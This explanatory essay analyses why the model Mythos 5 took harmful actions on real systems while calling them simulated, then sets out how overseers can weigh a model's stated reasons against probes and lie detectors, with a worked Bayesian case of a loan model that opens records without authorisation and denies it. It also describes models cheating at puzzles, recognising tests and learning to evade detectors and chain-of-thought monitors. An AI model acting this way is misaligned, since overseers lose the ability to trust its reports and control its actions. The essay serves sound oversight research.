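Sincere error is a plausible account of how the belief began. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation, and its first surroundings were simulated. Training may also have encouraged the assumption, since many training tasks use mock websites, which a model would be right to take for simulations. But sincere error doesn't explain why the model became more confident as evidence against its belief accumulated, or why it lowered its estimate of the risk when asked to justify continuing. A general habit of assuming simulation doesn't explain this either, because fresh instances of the same model judged most of the evidence to be real.

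The view that the model knowingly said something false has the least support. It rests mainly on the activation analyses, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The model stopped because of a line of text stating that the internet was real. If it had known this all along, the line would have given it no new information. This argument isn't conclusive, since a model making excuses might also stop once an excuse became untenable. Anthropic adds that the model gave contradictory answers, so at least one of them can't have been an honest report of its beliefs. But the contradictions may equally mean that it had no settled belief to report.

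Complete indifference also doesn't fit the effect of the unambiguous line or the results of Anthropic's later simulation of the incident, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did serious harm while writing that both were real. The model apparently either needed some version of the belief before it would act or produced one whenever it was going to act.

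A motivated belief combined with recklessness explains the most. On this account, the model favoured readings of the evidence that let it continue, and was willing to go ahead even when it had acknowledged some risk. The main alternative is that it was just staying consistent with what it had already written, which would be a bias without a motive. The momentum effect fits both accounts. Two results favour a drive to finish the task as the explanation. The research model gave up readily once it had permission to. Anthropic also trained a version of Mythos 5 on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, some of which rewarded accepting failure. That version reasoned with less bias, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Neither experiment tested the original incident directly, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

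Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its reasoning. The finding that Mythos 5 was reckless depends less on resolving this disagreement, because the model acknowledged that it might be dealing with real systems and went ahead without checking. That was reckless even if it sincerely thought the chance was small.

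An outside review may change parts of this picture. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent AI evaluator, investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators in such cases to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To do this, METR says, investigators need to be able to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

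## How to decide between conflicting accounts

Anthropic reversed its verdict on Mythos 5 after deciding it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. The new verdict also gave little weight to the model's activations, so the reversal does not show that internal evidence should override a model's words. Researchers have defended several other rules for settling such conflicts, and the choice of rule can determine whether a model stays in use.

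### Giving priority to internal evidence

A model's internal computation produced its decision, while its explanation may come from a later computation that didn't use the same information. Training can also teach a model to give whatever explanations people reward. These are good reasons to let internal evidence override a stated reason when the two conflict.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies a similar argument to regulation. It reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and argues that they increasingly assume there is evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective. Behavioural tests can't supply that evidence, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. Examining the models' internals might distinguish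 the two. The paper cites a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Their argument applies mainly to claims that something is absent. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has some ability, or that its bias stays within set limits. They also assume that the model conceals its objective perfectly. A model that reveals its objective in one test out of a thousand produces different results from a model without that objective, and a developer can run many thousands of tests.

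A bigger problem for the rule is that "internal evidence" covers findings of very different strength. Tiwari and colleagues found that most of the features a probe relies on may have little effect on the model's output. A probe may even get its information from the stated reason. When Li and colleagues compared probes on DeepSeek-14B with classifiers that saw only the words, the probes had no greater advantage on the model's own analyses than on another model's. An overseer can't check a stated reason with a probe that only detects what the model has written. An intervention that changes the original decision is much better evidence, and can justify overruling a stated reason.

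Seth and Sankarapu do not trust any single internal method either. They want developers to supply a probe, a patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and they give weight to agreement among the three. They think the strongest objection to this plan is that a result can be reproducible and still have no bearing on safety. Agreement helps, but all three methods examine the same model's internals, so one mistake about what a pattern represents could affect them all.

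### Giving priority to behaviour

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that researchers should start from a model's high-level characteristics, just as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough to read must leave out nearly everything. It is likely to omit the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases.

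They also think the field has a poor record. The essay describes the returns from a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent". Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, involved in one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

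The point about compression counts against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but overseers often need to explain only one decision. An account of why the loan model rejected the baker can leave out almost everything else the model does. Descriptions of behaviour, such as "Kimi avoids effort", are also compressed and leave out exceptions. The record has also improved since May 2025. Descriptions of Claude's activations, for example, helped Anthropic find the faulty training data behind some unexpected answers in Russian.

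Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying a model's internals through representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns spread across many neurons and includes steering. They object to explanations built up from small parts. Williams and colleagues reply that the charge of reductionism is misplaced, because mechanistic explanations need not favour the lowest level.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a more moderate position later in 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explains that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for real safety goals. Nanda draws on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could recognise tests. In that work, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The model had shown no misbehaviour in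 Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it misbehaved about 8% of the time when researchers subtracted from its activations a pattern associated with recognising tests.

In that case the behavioural evidence was misleading, and a fairly crude internal intervention revealed the problem. But in the team's own study of shutdown, reading the chain of thought and changing the prompt were enough to explain Gemini's behaviour. The pragmatic approach is therefore to use the simplest method that answers the question, whether or not it involves examining the model's internals.

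### Letting predictions decide

One rule is to believe whichever account better predicts what happens when something changes. People on both sides could accept this rule because it gives neither kind of evidence priority. Model forensics works this way, and so do tests of whether a model carried a 1 when adding. The rule can confirm a stated reason as well as refute it. It may also work on models more capable than the people or systems investigating them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a weaker investigator could learn a lot about a stronger model by observing it in many altered situations, but that this probably wouldn't work for superintelligence.

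Investigators can only compare accounts that someone has thought of. Two accounts may also make the same predictions in every test that an overseer has the resources to run, and a model that recognises a test may behave exactly as the innocent account predicts. Predicting the model's decisions is also not enough to settle a dispute about the steps it took to reach them.

A single decision may also be too little evidence to choose between two accounts. When a model seems to care more about appearing to succeed than about succeeding, it can be very hard to tell from one transcript whether this is misalignment or a lack of ability. The same post suggests checking whether the behaviour becomes more common when tasks are harder, oversight is weaker or the model has something to gain. Testing these conditions is useful even when the motive stays unclear. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated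 at puzzles, and the cheating was very hard to stop with prompts, but most of it disappeared when the model played against a human.

### Choosing the account that fits the question

Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often takes several overlapping models, each suited to a different purpose. An overseer who accepts this would first ask what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to change how the loan model treats a district needs to know which internal patterns matter, while a monitor may only need to know which applications the model is likely to get wrong.

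Li and colleagues propose a reporting standard in which a developer or auditor attaches a short statement to each claim about a model's reasoning. The statement names the property claimed and the material examined. It then traces a chain from the model to its written reasoning, from that reasoning to the answer, and from the reasoning and answer to a monitor's verdict. It marks each link the claim needs as supported, unsupported or assumed. One unsupported link rules the claim out, and an assumed link makes it conditional.

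They illustrate this with a university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to false claims of authority. Their evidence comes from the study in which DeepSeek-14B received misleading hints attributed to an expert. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, so they would let the university use it to flag answers swayed by such hints in similar cases. They would not let the university show students the chain of thought as a record of how the assistant reached its answer. But the monitor had seen the correct answers, so "similar cases" should include only questions whose answers the university already knows.

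Pluralism resolves a conflict only if the two accounts answer different questions. If a model's explanation includes a step that the model never took, that part of the explanation is false, however the auditor plans to use it. A company could also choose a question on which its model is sure to do well. Writing the question down before collecting the evidence makes that harder.

### Treating disagreement as a warning

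An overseer who can't tell which account is right can still restrict the model until someone finds out. This lets the overseer respond quickly, without first settling what the model believed. Detectors such as CIE-Scorer, which look for a mismatch between a model's text and its activations, are based on a related idea.

Many disagreements are harmless. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it added by carrying a 1 is no reason to stop using it for arithmetic. Agreement can also mislead, since a model that represents a harmful act as justified may not trigger a warning. How much a disagreement should worry an overseer depends on how often each source of evidence is wrong.

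### A worked example

Suppose the bank lets its loan model look up information on its own, and the model opens the baker's personal account records without authorisation. When an investigator asks about this, the model replies that it thought it had permission. But a probe trained to detect when a model represents an act as forbidden had fired just before the lookup. The investigator has to decide whether the model knew that the lookup was unauthorised.

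Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change the investigator's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the same evidence would appear in each case:

likelihood ratio = (chance of this evidence if the model knew) ÷ (chance of this evidence if it did not)

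The investigator starts with a 20% chance that the model knew, based on earlier investigations of unauthorised acts, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A model that knew would deny it 60% of the time, and a model that did not know would deny it 95% of the time, so the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63. On its own, the denial lowers the probability only from 20% to about 14%, because most models that knew would also deny it. An admission would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8.

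The probe fires for 80% of models that know an act is unauthorised and for 10% of models that don't, which also gives a ratio of 8. Combining the denial and the probe gives

0.25 × (0.6 ÷ 0.95) × (0.8 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.26

and odds of 1.26 correspond to a probability of 1.26 ÷ 2.26, or about 56%. If the probe's false-positive rate were 30% instead of 10%, the result would be only about 30%. Two investigators could therefore reach opposite conclusions simply because they disagree about how often the probe gives a false alarm.

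With the original rates, the possible combinations of evidence give these probabilities that the model knew:

| | Probe fires | Probe stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Model admits it knew | 94% | 31% |
| Model denies it knew | 56% | 3% |

Further investigation is most useful in the two cases where the model's account and the probe conflict, because those cases leave the most doubt. The evidence is most incriminating when the model admits the behavior and the probe also fires.

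The engineer now reruns the model from just before the lookup, adding a notice that personal records are off limits. The model opens them anyway in most runs. Suppose this would happen with 70% of models that had known and 20% of those that had not, a ratio of 3.5. The odds that the model had known then rise from 1.26 to 1.26 × 3.5 ≈ 4.4, and the probability rises from 56% to about 82%.

A more sceptical investigator would end up less sure. Someone who started at 5% would reach 21% after the denial and the probe, and 48% after the rerun. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that many reasonable people will start out sceptical, because many worrying cases have turned out to have innocent explanations and because sensational reports have made later reports less credible.

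### Where the error rates come from

To measure error rates like these, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. The same post describes how to make a matched pair of such cases. A model acting as an assistant has to pay back a friend. In one version, researchers secretly instruct it to send the money to an address one letter off from the friend's. In the other, the model pays the friend normally, and researchers then edit its context so that the misspelled address appears everywhere. Both records show a payment to the wrong address, but the model made it on purpose only in the first version. A good method of investigation should find wrongdoing in that version and not in the other.

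A detector's error rates also depend on how sensitive people make it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a lie detector that read a model's activations. It caught about 35% of lies when no false positives were allowed, and 99.8% when it could wrongly flag 25% of honest answers. An overseer who wants to clear a model would need the sensitive setting, because getting no alarm there almost rules out a lie. An alarm at that setting has a likelihood ratio of only about 4, so accusing a model would require the strict setting, where an alarm is strong evidence. Getting no alarm at the strict setting means little, because the detector misses most lies. These rates come from data similar to the detector's training data, and could be worse elsewhere.

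### Two readings of the same activations

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources' errors are independent. Suppose the engineer also uses a natural language autoencoder to describe the activation that set off the probe, and the description mentions breaking a rule. If this were independent evidence with another ratio of 8, the probability would rise from 56% to 91%.

But the probe and the autoencoder use the same activation. If the model had just read a passage about privacy rules, the activation might represent that passage, and both tools could wrongly indicate that the model knew it was doing wrong. The engineer should therefore ask how often the autoencoder gives such a description when the probe has already fired. Suppose it does so for 95% of the models that knew and 80% of those that did not. The ratio of these rates is only about 1.2, so the description raises the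 probability that the model knew from 56% to 60%. If the autoencoder gave such a description every time the probe fired, the probability would stay at 56%.

The model's denial could cause a similar problem, because a probe that reads activations after the denial may be responding to its text. This is why the example uses a reading from before the lookup. Rerunning the model is closer to independent evidence because it produces new behaviour. But a model that handles all text about privacy badly might both set off the probe and ignore the notice.

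### Searching for rare cases

The investigator could start from 20% because the bank already knew about an unauthorised lookup. If the bank instead checked a million old lookups in the same way, the model might have known it was breaking the rules in only 0.1% of them. Of the 1,000 cases where it knew, 480 would produce both a denial and an alarm, as would about 95,000 of the 999,000 cases where it did not know. The probability that the model knew, given a denial and an alarm, would then be about 0.5% instead of 56%.

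Even with a better probe, one that catches 95% of guilty cases and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, the probability that a flagged case is guilty would be only about 6%. Each investigation takes a lot of work, so *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a low false-positive rate as a precondition for model forensics.

Real searches can be much larger. When Anthropic looked for further incidents like those involving Mythos 5, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and none of similar or greater severity. Internet access is often harmless, so the flags were not false accusations. But because so few of them led to incidents this severe, a flag from a mass search can only be a reason to look further.

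### How sure an overseer needs to be

A probability does not determine what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the model knew, *F* the cost of acting against a model that did not know (a false alarm), and *M* the cost of failing to act against one that did (a miss). If a correct decision costs nothing, the expected costs are:

cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

cost of not acting = *p* × *M*

Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

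*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the bank is deciding whether staff must approve every lookup of personal records. An unnecessary approval rule would cost $10,000 in staff time, and leaving a model that knowingly breaks rules unsupervised would cost $90,000. The bank should require approval if the probability that the model knowingly breaks rules is above 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%.

A regulator is deciding whether to make the bank withdraw the model. A mistaken withdrawal would cost $4 million. Failing to withdraw a model that had known would cost $1 million, because the approval rule would already limit the damage. The regulator's threshold for ordering a withdrawal is therefore 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

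At 56%, the bank should require approval and the regulator should leave the model in use, even though they agree about what the model probably knew. If the model keeps opening the records in the rerun, the probability rises to 82% and the regulator should act. If it stops, the probability falls to about 32%, still well above the bank's threshold. The regulator therefore has a reason to wait for the result, but the bank does not.

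The formula is only as reliable as its estimates of harm, and it assumes that acting prevents the harm from a miss. If a miss would do a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.1%, and even the 0.5% from the mass search would justify action. This is a reason to look for less disruptive ways to act. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a developer has many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. It can accept a less useful model in exchange for closer monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power.

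### A procedure for settling a conflict

An overseer can combine parts of these rules. They should first check that the accounts conflict and don't just describe the same decision in different terms. They should also save what a rerun will need, including the full message history and a copy of the files the model was working with. If the model used live websites or other outside services, an exact rerun may be impossible, though another language model can sometimes simulate the services' responses.

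The next step is to restate each account as a prediction about something the overseer can change. "The model thought it had permission" and "the model knew it did not" are hard to compare as they stand. Put as predictions, they come apart:

| Change | If the model thought it had permission | If the model knew it did not |
|---|---|---|
| A notice just before the lookup forbids it | The model usually stops | The model usually carries on |
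| The bank's instructions clearly allow it | The probe still fires, because something else had set it off | The probe goes quiet |

The notice tests what the model does, and the change to the instructions tests what the probe detects. The second change is useful because a probe that responds to any mention of privacy would fire in both versions. If the overseer can't find a change for which the accounts imply different results, no available test can decide between them, and the overseer has to rely on how probable each account already seemed.

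Before running the test, the overseer should write down which results would favour each account. Seth and Sankarapu propose strict conditions for this. An independent body would set minimum standards in advance, such as an AUC of at least 0.95 for a probe on held-out cases. A fixed computing budget would prevent an outside verifier from searching until it found something incriminating. The verifier would publish the result even if it failed to reproduce the developer's evidence.

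Outside auditors can't yet apply all of this to the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu estimate that probes and small-scale patching can already run in secure hardware on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching isn't yet feasible on models with more than 405 billion. An auditor without internal access could still run the test with the notice, but couldn't answer the question about the probe.

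The overseer should then run both versions and an unchanged one many times, and update the probability using error rates from cases with known answers. A model that knew it was breaking the rules might still stop when it saw the notice, because it could no longer plausibly claim to have misunderstood. The worked example therefore gives the result a likelihood ratio of only 3.5.

The final report should state what the tests left unsettled. In the baker's case, the tests might show that the model likely knew it lacked permission, but not why it wanted the records, whether it would do the same with other kinds of data, or whether it recognised the rerun as a test. The statement that Li and colleagues propose would mark any conclusion that depends on those points as conditional or unsupported. The report should also name who or what judged the evidence. In Li and colleagues' study of computer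 code, a jury of language models unanimously accepted a confident explanation of a security flaw that did not exist. As such judges come to outperform people, agreement with human opinion will no longer be enough to validate them. Li and colleagues suggest checking the judges' verdicts against facts, for example by running a reported exploit to see if it works.

### Training until the disagreement disappears

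Suppose the bank retrains its loan model and rewards it whenever the probe's result matches the model's explanation. The model could earn this reward by giving honest explanations, or by continuing to open forbidden records while changing how it represents them so that the probe doesn't detect them. The reward would be the same in both cases, so the bank couldn't use it to tell which change had happened.

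Before this training, the probe fired for 80% of models that knew and 10% of those that did not. If it afterwards fires for 10% of both, its likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1, and whether or not it fires is no longer evidence of whether a model knew. The bank would see fewer disagreements only because it had lost a source of evidence, but it might take the drop as proof that the training had worked.

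Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can produce either honest models or models that evade the detector, depending on how accurate the detector is, how freely the model explores during training and how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour. An overseer therefore can't assume that the detector still works after training, or that it has stopped working.

The same danger applies to written reasoning. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), rewarding models for doing well on a monitor made their reasoning less informative and the monitor less accurate. In some settings this happened even when training rewarded only success at the task. Adding a reward for reasoning that carried information about the output kept the monitor's accuracy high. But the reasoning could still leave out the real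 cause, as with Bakker and Anwar's similar method.

Developers may also train models to produce the evidence that regulators ask for. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a company could produce a model with a pattern that a probe easily recognises but that does little to control the model's behaviour in use. Even just choosing the model version that sets off the fewest alarms would favour versions that happen to evade the detector.

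The bank would do better to fix the cause of the behaviour, for instance by clarifying its rules on personal records and training the model to ask when it is unsure. It should keep the probe and some of its tests out of that training, and keep a copy of the original model for comparison. Afterwards, it should remeasure the probe's error rates on models that have had the same training and whose motives researchers already know.
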